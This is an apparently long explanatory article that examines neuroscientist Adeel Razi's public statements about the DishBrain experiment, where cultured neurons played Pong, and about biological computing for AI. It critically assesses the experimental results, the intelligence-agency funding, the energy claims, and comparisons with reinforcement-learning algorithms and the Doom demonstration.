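# Adeel Razi's public statements on brain cells in a dish and the future of AI

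## What was the DishBrain experiment, and what was Razi's part in it?

DishBrain is a system that joins living brain cells to a computer. The cells grow in a flat layer on a chip, and their electrical activity moves the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up, developed it with university scientists. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) gave the main account of it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, published online in the journal *Neuron* that October. By "sentience" they meant responsiveness to sensory impressions, a usage that other scientists disputed. Adeel Razi, one of the paper's ten authors, is a neuroscientist who has since told general audiences a good deal about what living neurons could mean for AI.

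Razi moved into neuroscience from engineering. According to Monash Lens' *Engineering to neuroscience*, he grew up in Karachi, worked on wireless technology for his PhD in Sydney, then cold-emailed Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. Friston hired him, and he stayed for six years. Monash University now lists him as professor of computational neuroscience and director of its Computational Neuroscience Laboratory.

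In February 2023, Do (2023) interviewed Razi for CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supports him as a scholar. Razi said that the DishBrain project began in 2019 and that his role was to provide academic leadership, computational expertise and a theoretical framework. In the contribution list at the end of the *Neuron* paper, Kagan (2022) likewise credits Razi with helping to conceive the study and revise the text. Other people grew the cells, wrote the software, ran the sessions and analysed the data.

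Cortical Labs stood to gain from a good result, and it employed the lead author, Brett Kagan. Kagan and Andy Kitchen held shares in the company and an interest in related patents, and the company funded related work by two other authors. The paper's declaration lists no such interest for Razi, whose own funding came from Australian public research bodies. But he has continued the collaboration. Monash's records show him leading a project on "neural computers" from the end of 2023, with Kagan as a partner and funding from Australia's Office of National Intelligence.

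### How a dish of cells moves a paddle

Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* mentions earlier work by the neuroengineer Steve Potter, whose group reported in 2008 that cultured rat neurons could show goal-directed learning. Potter's dishes had dozens of electrodes and only rodent cells, whereas DishBrain had thousands of electrodes and the team also tried human cells.

The mouse cells came from the cortex of embryos, and each chip held about 800,000 of them. The human cells started as skin cells from newborns, which laboratories had turned into stem cells. The DishBrain team grew the stem cells into cortical neurons, with about a million on each chip. Mouse cultures were ready after about ten days, while human cultures took about eighty with the slower of the two growing methods.

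The chip was a multielectrode array, whose electrodes both stimulate the cells on top of them and record the cells' activity. It had about 26,000 electrodes on eight square millimetres. The software recorded from 1,024 of them and sent signals to the cells through eight.

Those eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture in two ways. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed. The pulse rate indicated the ball's distance, rising steadily from four pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to forty when it reached the paddle's side.

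For the output, the team marked out other patches of the chip as "motor regions", some for up and some for down. Every ten milliseconds the software counted the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) in each region, and the paddle moved in the direction of the busier regions. Few cultures are evenly active, and an uneven one would have driven the paddle into a corner, so the software made one correction, scaling the activity on each side towards a common level. It used no machine learning between the cells and the paddle, so no program could do the learning for them.

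The setup is a closed loop in which the cells' activity changes the game and the state of the game changes the signals sent back to the cells, with a delay of about five milliseconds. During pilot work, the team found that the software was counting some of its own stimulation pulses as neural firing. They replaced the filter with a stricter one that ignored all motor readings whenever a pulse went out.

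When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received the same feedback each time: all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the electrodes fired in random places and at random times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

### Why noise should teach anything

Animal trainers use food as a reward, and programmers who train game-playing software use a numerical score, but neither works on neurons in a dish. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, including Razi and Kagan, wrote in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) that nobody knows what a given culture of neurons finds rewarding. Kagan similarly said in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* that the team had no access to a dopamine system through which to offer incentives.

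They turned instead to Friston's free energy principle, the theory that living systems act so as to make their sensory input more predictable. The mathematics starts from surprise. Suppose a system carries an internal model of its surroundings, and the model gives a sensory input *o* the probability *p(o)*. The surprise of that input is −ln *p(o)*, which is close to zero for something expected and large for something unlikely. Surprise is generally hard to calculate directly, so the theory works with a quantity named variational free energy, *F*, which can never be smaller than surprise:

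*F* ≥ −ln *p(o)*

Lowering *F* therefore limits how large surprise can be. A system can lower *F* by improving its model so that it predicts the input better, or by acting on the world so that the input matches its predictions.

The random pulses after a miss have no pattern, so a better model does little to help the neurons predict them. The neurons' remaining option is to prevent the pulses by firing in a way that moves the paddle to the ball. If the principle holds for neurons in a dish, noise after a miss and a regular signal after a hit should be enough to improve play, without any reward. "Belief" and "surprise" here are names for terms in an equation and do not imply that the cells feel anything.

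The idea had some earlier support. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes work by Takuya Isomura and colleagues in which rat neurons received two mixed signals and gradually became selective for one source or the other, as the principle implies. But those cultures could not influence the signals they received.

### What happened

Each session lasted twenty minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen over 399 sessions, and also compared the neurons with several controls. They measured average rally length, the number of hits before a miss.

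| What moved the paddle | Cultures or chips | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, next 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 11 cultures | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Chip with nutrient liquid but no cells | 6 chips | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurons with no signal about the ball | 20 cultures | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Random noise from a computer | 3 random seeds | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

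Only the human and mouse neurons that received signals about the ball improved significantly. The groups differed sizeably in how they changed (a partial eta squared of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1). In the last fifteen minutes, the human cultures outperformed the empty chip by 0.83 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) and the mouse cultures by 0.55, which are conventionally considered large and medium effects.

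The cultures still played Pong very poorly. After practice they managed about one hit per rally, and in roughly half of all rallies the paddle missed the first ball. An empty chip, where only background noise could move the paddle, averaged 0.87 hits per rally. Human neurons therefore added about one hit in every four rallies, and mouse neurons about one in every seven. After practice, 10.6% of the human cultures' rallies had more than three hits, compared with 9.3% for the empty chip, which was not a significant difference. The figure for the mouse cultures was slightly higher, at 12.2%.

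The human cultures also started well below the empty chip. Nobody has established why, though Kagan and colleagues suggest either poor early control of the paddle or a kind of exploration. About half of the human cultures' improvement only brought them up to where the empty chip had started, so saying that rally length rose by two-thirds is true but makes the result sound bigger than it was.

The paper's tiny p-values probably overstate how certain the result is. The degrees of freedom in the supplementary tables (394, from 399 sessions in five groups) imply that the analysis treated every session as an independent case, but sessions from the same dish are likely to resemble each other. The number of cultures, twenty, is therefore a better guide to the amount of evidence than the 239 sessions. The experimenters also knew which condition they were running, although they hid the labels where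 possible before the final analysis.

### Was it the feedback?

The better evidence comes from a follow-up of 486 sessions, in which the team changed what happened after a hit or a miss. Some cultures got the normal feedback. Others got silence instead of noise after a miss, for the same length of time, and no signal after a hit. In a third condition, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss and play continued, so the cells' actions didn't affect the feedback.

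In the last fifteen minutes, cultures with normal feedback scored 43% above their own resting level, compared with 21% for cultures with silence and 8% for cultures with no feedback. Only the cultures with normal feedback improved significantly during the session. Since all the cultures received the signals about the ball, those signals alone cannot account for the learning. In a separate control that supports this conclusion, kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, did hardly better than a chip with no cells.

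It is less clear whether unpredictability caused the effect. The signal after a miss was random, but it also had twice the voltage of the signal after a hit, a twentieth of the pulse rate and forty times the duration. Any of these differences could matter. Isomura told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were seeking a predictable environment or responding to some other aspect of the signals. Kagan and colleagues suggest that rapid, regular pulses stabilise the connections in use at the time while random ones disrupt them, which would fit either explanation. They treat this mechanism as a possible way for the free energy principle to operate in cells, but one could equally accept the mechanism without the principle.

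Kagan and colleagues tried to test the principle more directly, using the irregularity of the cells' firing (its entropy) as a stand-in for surprise. Irregularity was lower during play than at rest, and it jumped after the noise, both as predicted. But it rose even higher after silence, and the cultures learned less with silence than with noise. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but "not conclusive", which seems right. The later simulations by Friston and colleagues reproduced the cultures' play from free energy minimisation alone, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that real neurons work this way.

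The experiment lacked a useful control, a culture that gets the same bursts of noise at moments unrelated to its play. Without it, one cannot fully distinguish between learning from the consequences of an action and the effect of intermittent electrical stimulation itself. Kagan and colleagues list this kind of stimulation as future work.

Two years later, an experiment with a gel made the need for such controls clearer. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a slab of water-rich gel to a simulated game of Pong. Electric fields quickly move the ions in the gel, and the ions drift back slowly, so earlier stimulation leaves a trace. The gel got better at the game, by about 10% according to Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*. Because a gel has no neurons, rising scores alone are weak evidence of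 anything brain-like, and the case for DishBrain rests on the comparisons between kinds of feedback.

### What the experiment left untested

DishBrain gives reasonable evidence that a layer of neurons can adapt its activity to feedback, within minutes, on one simple task. Kagan and colleagues call this "synthetic biological intelligence", the company's name for goal-directed behaviour in living neurons joined to computer hardware. They did not measure the system's energy use or give the cells a second task. They also did not design a proper test of long-term memory, but scores did not improve over three days of testing, and the cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session". They point out that cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory.

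These gaps matter because of continual learning, an ability Razi raised with Do. Continual learning, or lifelong learning, means picking up new tasks one after another while keeping the old ones. A person who learns to drive, for example, can still ride a bicycle. Artificial neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If a programmer trains a network to play Pong well and then trains it on a different game, it may no longer be able to play Pong. In the same interview, in early 2023, Razi said the next experiments would look at whether cultures could learn several tasks without forgetting the first.

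Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. If one player returns most serves after 70 rallies and another needs 7,000 to do the same, the first is more sample-efficient. For DishBrain, the natural unit of experience is the rally. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) counted about 69 rallies in an average session, so they allowed each learning algorithm in their comparison 70. A sample-efficient learner may still use a lot of energy, and it may not end up the better player, because software that improves slowly at first can play millions of rallies, while a dish plays about 200 an hour.

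## What has Razi told the public about brain cells and the future of AI?

Razi has described two ways in which brain cells in a dish might matter for AI, and he often moves between them within a single answer. Researchers could study how the cells learn and use what they find to write better software for ordinary chips, or engineers could use the cells themselves as the computer. If researchers found out how neurons manage continual learning, programmers could copy the method into silicon AI, which would run without living cells. A computer made of neurons would need its cells kept alive for as long as anyone wanted to use it, but it could be useful even if nobody understood how it learned.

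Software that imitates how a brain learns still runs on a chip and uses as much electricity as the chip needs. Brains' low power use is therefore a more direct reason to compute with neurons than to learn from them.

Razi's known public statements on brain cells and AI come from interviews, talks and press releases. His one bylined article for general readers is about psilocybin. He wrote it with Devon Stoliker in October 2022, and Monash Lens republished it as *The magic mushroom experience*.

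### From Lahore to the DishBrain paper

Razi began with what AI could learn from neurons. On 7 January 2020, nearly three years before the DishBrain paper, he gave a talk on "neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence" at LUMS, a university in Lahore. According to LUMS's *Monash University Research Fellow Delivers Talk on Neuroscience-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he contrasted deep learning, "essentially a black-box approach", with models of how the brain produces memory and decisions. He suggested that neuroscience could help engineers build machines that cope with fast-changing surroundings as brains do. He closed with early work towards showing that cultured neurons could play Pong. He presented this work as a case of active inference, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action.

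By October 2022 the experiment was in print and his language was much bolder. In Monash University's press release for the paper, Razi described the culture's task as one "in which they exhibit sentience" and predicted "far-reaching consequences for technology, health, and society". He said that evolution had tuned our brains over hundreds of millions of years, and that it now seemed people could "harness this incredibly powerful and cheap biological intelligence". He gave no date, and his only qualification was "it seems". He also moves quickly from brains, which are certainly powerful, to a dish of cells that averaged about one hit per rally.

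Kagan, the lead author, was more guarded in the same release, describing the result as "something that resembles intelligence". Kagan's next experiment would test whether alcohol made the cells play worse. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, talked about epilepsy and dementia.

### "Futuristic sci-fi stuff"

Razi gave a fuller account four months later, when Do interviewed him for CIFAR in February 2023. He said the DishBrain team wanted "a different sort of computing paradigm, with a biological substrate". A human brain processes a lot of information very quickly on about as much energy as a light bulb, so he suggested that brain cells might serve as low-energy units in "biological AI chips". He immediately added, "It's a bit of a wild concept."

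He also called the biological neuron "the only known architecture capable of supporting general adaptive intelligence". The argument is that brains are intelligent and made of neurons, so neurons can support intelligence. It does not address how much of a brain's ability comes from its structure, which a flat layer of cells lacks.

Do then asked what it would take to scale the work up into a computing platform. Razi called this "truly futuristic sci-fi stuff" and said the team's roadmap pointed to 2040. He did not give a calendar year for computing with neurons in any of his other known statements. He also did not specify what the platform should be able to do by 2040, so people could disagree then about whether the forecast had come true.

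In the short term, he planned to learn from neurons. Researchers could test their ideas on living cells instead of "inaccurate simulated brain models". He mentioned two mechanisms that might explain continual learning in brains: replay, in which a brain reactivates patterns from earlier experience, and neurogenesis, the growth of new neurons. Understanding them, he said, would "help to build better AI systems". He hoped his psychedelics research would eventually do the same by explaining altered states of consciousness.

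### The grant from Australia's intelligence community

On 19 July 2023, the Australian Research Council (2023) released the results of the National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants competition, in which Razi's project won almost A$600,000. By 21 July, Musto (2023) had reported the award for Fox News in *Australian DishBrain researchers receive more than $400K*, which gives the sum in US dollars.

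The Australian Research Council administers the scheme. According to the council's *RGS Update* (2023), that year's awards were announced by the Office of National Intelligence, which leads Australia's intelligence agencies, and a science and technology centre within Defence. Monash's project records name the Office of National Intelligence as Razi's funder, so the phrase "national defence funding", which the university used in one version of its announcement, is slightly imprecise.

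The guidelines for the next round, the Australian Research Council's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG) 2023* (2023), came out on the same day as Razi's result. Under these guidelines, the scheme's first objective is to support "excellent fundamental research" in areas that the intelligence agencies have chosen. Its other aims include training researchers and building ties between universities and the agencies. Each grant in that round was worth between A$400,000 and A$800,000 and lasted up to three years.

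In that round, intelligence officials first picked out the proposals that fitted their priorities, then academic assessors scored the full applications, and the Office of National Intelligence made the final choice. Applicants also had to estimate how close their technology was to practical use, but the estimate did not count towards the decision. If Razi's round worked in much the same way, the award shows that officials considered the research relevant and good, but not that they expected a working neural computer soon. The Office of National Intelligence's *Funding for innovative intelligence research announced*, which covers an earlier round, lists projects including explosives detection and machine learning for miniature satellites.

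According to Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding*, Razi's team would grow human brain cells to understand the biological mechanisms behind continual learning. Razi said that self-driving cars, autonomous drones, delivery robots and wearable devices would need "a new type of machine intelligence" that could keep learning throughout its lifetime. The claim that current AI "cannot do this" is Monash's wording, not a quotation from Razi.

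His other remarks in the announcement were about computing with neurons. He said the research would create "programmable biological computing platforms" and that the technology "may eventually surpass the performance of existing, purely silicon-based hardware". He expected the results to matter for robotics, brain-machine interfaces and drug discovery, among other fields, "giving Australia a significant strategic advantage". That last phrase suits a funder concerned with national security, and he does not use it in his interviews.

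Razi's final quotation combines both ideas. He first said that the money would go towards improved AI that could "replicate the learning capacity" of the cultured cells, which such AI could do without containing any neurons. He then said that this would help the team scale up its hardware and methods until they became "a viable replacement for in silico computing" (computing on silicon chips). A reader could easily conclude that the A$600,000 was going towards a replacement for silicon, when the project's stated aim was to find out how neurons learn. He did not mention the 2040 roadmap, which he had brought up only five months earlier.

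### Explaining it to engineers

On 16 August 2023, *create*, the magazine of Engineers Australia, published an interview with Razi titled *One giant leap for biological engineering* (Hardy, 2023). In it, he said that the researchers wanted to "exploit and control the computational power of a human brain", which describes computing with neurons as strongly as any press release does.

The rest was mostly about learning. Razi complained that developers train current AI tools with "huge amounts of data and energy" to do "one specific task very well", and that the tools then suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Hardy presented this as a problem with large language models such as ChatGPT, although "one specific task" doesn't describe a chatbot well. Razi said that people learn a great deal from very little data and are "very energy efficient". He admitted that "we don't entirely know what the brain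 mechanisms of lifelong learning are."

Without that knowledge, programmers have nothing to copy, which is the reason for studying the cells. Razi thought researchers would gain a "mechanistic understanding" of various brain functions within three to five years. Counting from the interview, that means between August 2026 and August 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. He also expected the work to help with dementia and drug discovery. He expected brain-controlled robotic limbs and more efficient computing to take longer.

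Hardy also paraphrased Razi as saying that DishBrain was still at an early stage but could in future outperform silicon-only computers, especially at tasks that call for flexible behaviour. This is narrower than the July claim about surpassing silicon hardware, which did not mention any type of task.

### Nuclear power stations and "living systems"

Razi returned to Karachi to give a public lecture at Habib University on 14 January 2025. According to an account the university published six weeks later (Habib University, 2025), he said that a human brain needs far less energy than large language models such as ChatGPT, which consume as much as "several nuclear power plants" supply. This compares a single brain with machines that serve many millions of people.

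He also distinguished his work with Cortical Labs from brain-inspired software, saying, "We are not just emulating the brain—we are directly using biological neurons". Yet his closing remark in Habib University's account was about learning from brains. He said that understanding their "remarkable efficiency and adaptability" could lead to AI that was sustainable as well as intelligent. The university's writer used "reinforcement mechanisms" to explain how the cells play, but Razi's explanation followed the free energy principle. He said the neurons respond to predictable signals and seek "to minimize uncertainty".

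In August 2025, Razi said in a press release that a study by Khajehnejad and colleagues "hints at living systems that can outlearn machines". The study compared cultures with learning algorithms over about 70 rallies. Razi was commenting on his own results, since the reference list of *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) includes both him and Kagan among the study's authors. "Hints at" qualifies the claim, but "outlearn" is a broad word for a comparison of how much each player improved at one game over a short run of practice.

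Razi also spoke on a panel that Monash's Turner Institute held for foreign consular staff in Melbourne. The panel probably took place after August 2023, because Hardy called Razi an associate professor that month and Monash Lens' undated *From AI to living computers* calls him a professor. It is unclear whether the panel came before or after the 2025 statements. Razi asked the audience to imagine placing lab-grown brain cells on an electronic surface and letting them communicate. He also argued that ethical oversight must come before innovation. In Hardy's article, the ethical concerns came from Simon Longstaff, the head of the Ethics Centre, who asked whether cell donors would share in the benefits and whether the cells might one day feel pain.

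In the rest of the Monash Lens passage on biocomputers, the article's writer, not Razi, describes them as "far behind AI in capability" and limited to simple tasks. The writer also says they solve problems "a lot more efficiently" than AI models.

### Two ideas, one set of statements

Sorting the statements by idea shows how rarely Razi gave a time horizon.

| Statement | Learning from neurons | Computing with neurons | Time horizon | Qualification |
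|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk in Lahore, January 2020 | Neuroscience can help build better machines | Pong, as a demonstration | None reported | Pong work still in progress |
| Press release, October 2022 | Not mentioned | "powerful and cheap biological intelligence" | None | "it seems" |
| CIFAR interview, February 2023 | Use cultures to find out how brains keep memories | "biological AI chips" | Short term for learning; 2040 for computing | "wild", "sci-fi" |
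| Press release, July 2023 | Machines that copy how neurons learn | "viable replacement" for silicon | None | "may eventually" |
| *create* interview, August 2023 | Find out how lifelong learning works | Could beat silicon at flexible tasks | Three to five years for understanding brain functions; longer for computing | "don't entirely know" |
| Lecture in Karachi, January 2025 | Brains as a guide to sustainable AI | "directly using biological neurons" | None reported | None reported |
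| Press release, August 2025 | Not mentioned | "outlearn machines" | None | "hints at" |
| Monash panel, probably after August 2023 | None reported | Brain cells on an electronic surface | None reported | Ethical oversight first |

Razi's only reported time frames come from interviews. His press-release quotations contain some of his largest promises, each with a cautious word or two, but they do not indicate whether he means five years or fifty. The format probably explains part of this. A press officer needs a sentence that a newspaper will print, whereas an interviewer can ask a follow-up question, and Razi offered the year 2040 only when Do asked him about scaling up. The account of the Karachi lecture also gives no time frame, but he may have given dates and doubts that the university's writer left out.

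Razi's point of comparison changed over these years. In the 2022 release he praised the brain as powerful and cheap without mentioning any particular AI system. In Karachi he compared it with ChatGPT on electricity use, and in August 2025 the comparison was about learning. He did not become steadily bolder or more cautious. He was already talking about harnessing biological intelligence in October 2022, and his 2025 comment about outlearning machines is, if anything, better hedged.

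None of Razi's dated statements is from 2026. The closest source from that year is a PhD advertisement from his laboratory, which was online in August but is not in his own words. The advertisement, Monash University's *Neuroscience-inspired Artificial Intelligence (NeruroAI)*, describes a project to investigate how principles of brain computation can inform the next generation of AI. Synthetic biological intelligence, which uses living neurons, is the last possible direction listed.

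## Do the claims about energy, learning and outperforming AI hold up?

### Energy

Razi's case for computing with neurons starts from the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, according to estimates that Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, brings together. The CL1, the commercial computer containing living human neurons that Cortical Labs launched in 2025, holds about 800,000 of them, as reported in IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). If those cells used energy at the same rate as cells in a brain, together they would need

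800,000 × (20 W ÷ 86,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00019 W,

or 0.19 milliwatts.

The machine around the cells needs far more power than they do. Cortical Labs puts a CL1 at about 25 watts, which is more than a whole human brain uses and roughly 130,000 times the estimate for the cells. Part of that power runs the pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filtration that keep the cells alive. The Next Web first reported 850 to 1,000 watts per unit in *A data centre rack running on living neurons*, then corrected this in August 2026 because the figure is for a full rack. A rack of twenty units draws 800 to 1,000 watts, so each dish of neurons accounts for 40 to 50 watts.

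Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, has said the energy use is lower than a handheld calculator's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. That may be true of the cells alone, but it can't be true of a machine that uses 25 watts.

Even with the right wattage, we can't judge a machine's efficiency without knowing how much work it does. The useful measure is energy per result, which is power multiplied by time, divided by the number of results. Suppose a CL1 played Pong as well as the human cell cultures did in 2022, when they managed about 0.26 more hits per rally than an empty chip, at about 200 rallies an hour. The cells would contribute some 50 extra hits an hour. The whole machine would use about 1,700 joules per extra hit, enough to run a human brain for nearly a minute and a half. The cells' own share of that energy would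 be about a hundredth of a joule. A few lines of ordinary code that move the paddle towards the ball would hardly ever miss, and they could run on a chip drawing milliwatts.

The overhead might shrink if engineers could keep many more cells alive with the same equipment. This is possible in principle, since a whole human body, brain included, runs on about 100 watts. But a brain's efficiency also depends on how it is built. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* points out that cultures lack a brain's architecture and structured sensory input, so a dish may do much less with each joule.

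The comparison with language models is also less one-sided than Razi suggested in Karachi, where he compared one brain with several nuclear power plants. Tian-Ming Fu, a Princeton engineer who also works with living neurons, said in Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing* that a brain uses "about one millionth" of the power of today's AI systems for similar tasks. A million times 20 watts is 20 megawatts, about the power of a data centre that serves a great many people at once.

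Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word instead. A person speaking 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. The twelve language models in the comparison used less than that on data-centre chips, but only because the chips process many users' requests together, which spreads out the energy needed to move the model's data in and out of memory. A word is also a crude unit of thought, and the figure leaves out training, where biology has the advantage. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train one fairly small language model with ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers). If brains have a large energy advantage over current AI, it is more likely to be in learning than in answering questions.

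### What "outlearn machines" can mean

The 2025 study behind Razi's phrase "outlearn machines" appeared in *Cyborg and Bionic Systems*, with Razi as the fifth of six authors. In it, Khajehnejad and colleagues compared DishBrain cultures with three learning algorithms at Pong: DQN, which estimates how much future reward each move will bring, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the probability of each move directly. All three algorithms date from the 2010s and have done well at Atari games.

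Each algorithm started from scratch 150 times and played 70 episodes (rallies) each time. The cultures' results came from 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. Khajehnejad and colleagues tested the algorithms under three conditions to check whether a large, detailed input was slowing them down.

| Learner | What it received about the game | Significant rise in average rally length | Significant rise in share of long rallies |
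|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse cultures | Pulses on eight electrodes giving the ball's distance and its height relative to the paddle | Both | Both |
| Algorithms with images | The difference between two successive frames of 40 × 40 pixels | None | A2C only |
| Algorithms with coordinates | Changes in four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's top and bottom | None | None |
| Algorithms with the ball's position | The ball's height in eight steps, and its distance | None | A2C only |

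In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every algorithm, whichever input the algorithm received. However, the distributions of hits per minute did not differ significantly, and A2C with the ball's position had a larger share of long rallies than the human cultures. The human cultures improved the most in relative terms, but they started badly, and A2C and PPO with coordinates both beat them in the first five minutes.

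The inputs to the algorithms and the cultures were less equal than they look. The ball-position condition was meant to resemble DishBrain most closely, but the algorithms received the ball's height on the court, while the cultures received its height relative to the paddle. A player who doesn't know where the paddle is can't tell which way to move it. In the coordinates condition, as the paper describes it, the algorithms received only the changes between frames, which give the direction of travel but not the positions. Both conditions also used very simple networks with no hidden layers. All the algorithms did worse on these sparser inputs than on images. Khajehnejad and colleagues treat this as evidence that large inputs were not the algorithms' problem, but missing information would explain it at least as well. The image condition is therefore the fairest of the three, and the cultures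 still outperformed the algorithms on rally length there.

The cultures won because the contest was short. In an earlier version of the work, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues continued training the algorithms with images for 11,000 episodes, and all three learned the game. In the 2025 paper they extended the training to tens of thousands of episodes, by which point all three had overtaken the cultures. A dish would need more than two days of non-stop play to complete even 11,000 rallies, and the 2022 cultures showed no improvement from one day to the next.

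It also matters which algorithms the cells were compared with. Khajehnejad and colleagues did not include a model-based algorithm, which learns to predict the game as well as play it, though they note that other researchers have proposed such algorithms as a way to learn from fewer examples. They did test a program based on Friston's idea of active inference, and found that it learned faster than the standard methods. Because that program ran on silicon, it is better evidence for copying ideas from neuroscience than for replacing chips with cells.

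Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe released a second comparison in May 2026, without Razi as an author. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used CL1 units to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest in front, to the left, or to the right or behind. Their activity then made the agent go forward or turn. The team tried 1,296 ways of delivering the signals to 26 cultures, over more than 4,000 hours. They shortlisted 64, repeated each four times, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With those settings, the cultures scored significantly higher than a tuned DQN given the same number of steps (150).

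This is a second task on which neurons beat an algorithm when both have little experience, and it used newer hardware. But the cultures' 150 steps don't include the 4,000 hours spent searching for the best settings. If the team used the same trials to choose those settings and to compare them with DQN, the margin is probably inflated as well. The search is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's suggestion that cultures arguably need no such fine-tuning. And the task is easy to program, because the signal practically gives away the right move. Software built to turn towards the smell, or go forward if it is straight ahead, would need no practice.

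"Outlearn machines" is defensible if it means that cultures starting from scratch improved their average score more than a few standard algorithms did over a very short run. It does not mean that the cultures played better than machines can, or that they learn faster than every machine.

### Learning a second task

As of December 2026, neither Razi's team nor any other group appears to have published a test in which cultures learned a second task without forgetting the first. Whether they can do this was the question behind the grant Razi won in 2023. In 2025, Khajehnejad and colleagues still described long-term learning in cultures as an open question, and they left it to future work to test whether cultures can transfer what they learn to different tasks.

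Two papers provide related evidence. *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* reports that repeated training makes cultures better at recognising patterns, and cites earlier work on cultures storing memories in parallel. Continual learning partly depends on storing several memories, but a proper test would also show that an older skill survives training on a new one. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* describes an experiment in which organoids (three-dimensional clumps of cultured tissue) learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. This extends the evidence of learning to another kind of tissue and a different task, but the organoids still learned only one task.

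The neurons' short lifespan is a practical obstacle. Cortical Labs says the neurons in a CL1 work for about six months, after which the owner has to replace them. A software developer can copy a trained artificial network in seconds, but whatever the neurons have learned is lost when they are replaced, unless someone finds a way to transfer it.

Brains keep learning throughout life, so Razi has good reason to look to neurons for ideas. Other researchers are trying brain-inspired methods in software, without living cells. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a conventional network learned to recognise some of the ten handwritten digits, but its accuracy on them fell to between 20% and 30% after it learned the rest. A sparsely connected, brain-inspired network largely avoided this loss, with the help of a small set of rehearsal material in place of the original images. In *Unipolar Neuron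 Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026), each task switches off a different set of the branches through which the artificial neurons receive their inputs. Each connection also becomes slower to change, depending on how it has changed recently.

Razi's 2023 remark that AI tools do "one specific task very well" suits a network trained only to play Pong, but it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 even less than it fitted ChatGPT at the time. A model that does many tasks can still struggle to keep learning new ones, and Razi was right about that weakness. Developers usually train a language model on a huge mixture of material and then fix its parameters before release. The model can use information from a conversation or look things up in stored notes, but neither normally changes its parameters. To build new knowledge into the model itself, developers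 have to train it again, which can damage older skills. Olin-Ammentorp still lists limited long-term learning among the weaknesses of modern AI, and points out that brains have no separate training phase.

### Neurons at work in 2026

As of December 2026, a single silicon-based model can hold a conversation, write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. Living neurons in a dish have done nothing comparable, so the more informative question is how much the cells contributed to their best results.

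In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs as saying that the 200,000 cells play "a lot like a beginner". They often die in the game. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software and published it online as *doom-neuron* under the name SeanCole02. An artificial network, the encoder, takes in the picture and the distances to nearby walls and sets which electrodes fire and how strongly. The neurons respond with spikes, which a second piece of software, the decoder, converts into moves. PPO, one of the algorithms that lost to the cultures at Pong, trains the encoder to get better scores.

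The software that sends signals to the cells (the encoder) and the software that reads their output both learn, so improvement in the game could come from either program or from the cells. Cole gives two reasons for crediting the cells. The system learned nothing when he replaced their spikes with random numbers or zeros, and the scores still went up when he stopped the encoder from changing.

The test with random numbers shows that the signal has to pass through the neurons, but the result would be the same if they only relayed it. Freezing the encoder is a better test, but SeanCole02 does not say whether the decoder was also frozen, and by default it continues to learn. The documentation includes no data from either test. Buntz is more sceptical and quotes Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the moves itself. In the documentation,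 that warning applies to an optional, more complex decoder. The video used a simple linear one, which is less able to do this. The cells are certainly part of the working system, but nobody outside the project can yet tell how much of the learning they do.

Playing a version of Doom takes very little computing power. *tiny-doom-defender*, a model with only 1.1 million parameters, plays one scenario in real time on an ordinary processor, using only the picture. It averaged 23 kills a game over 1,000 games. Cole's documentation gives no scores and covers other scenarios, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

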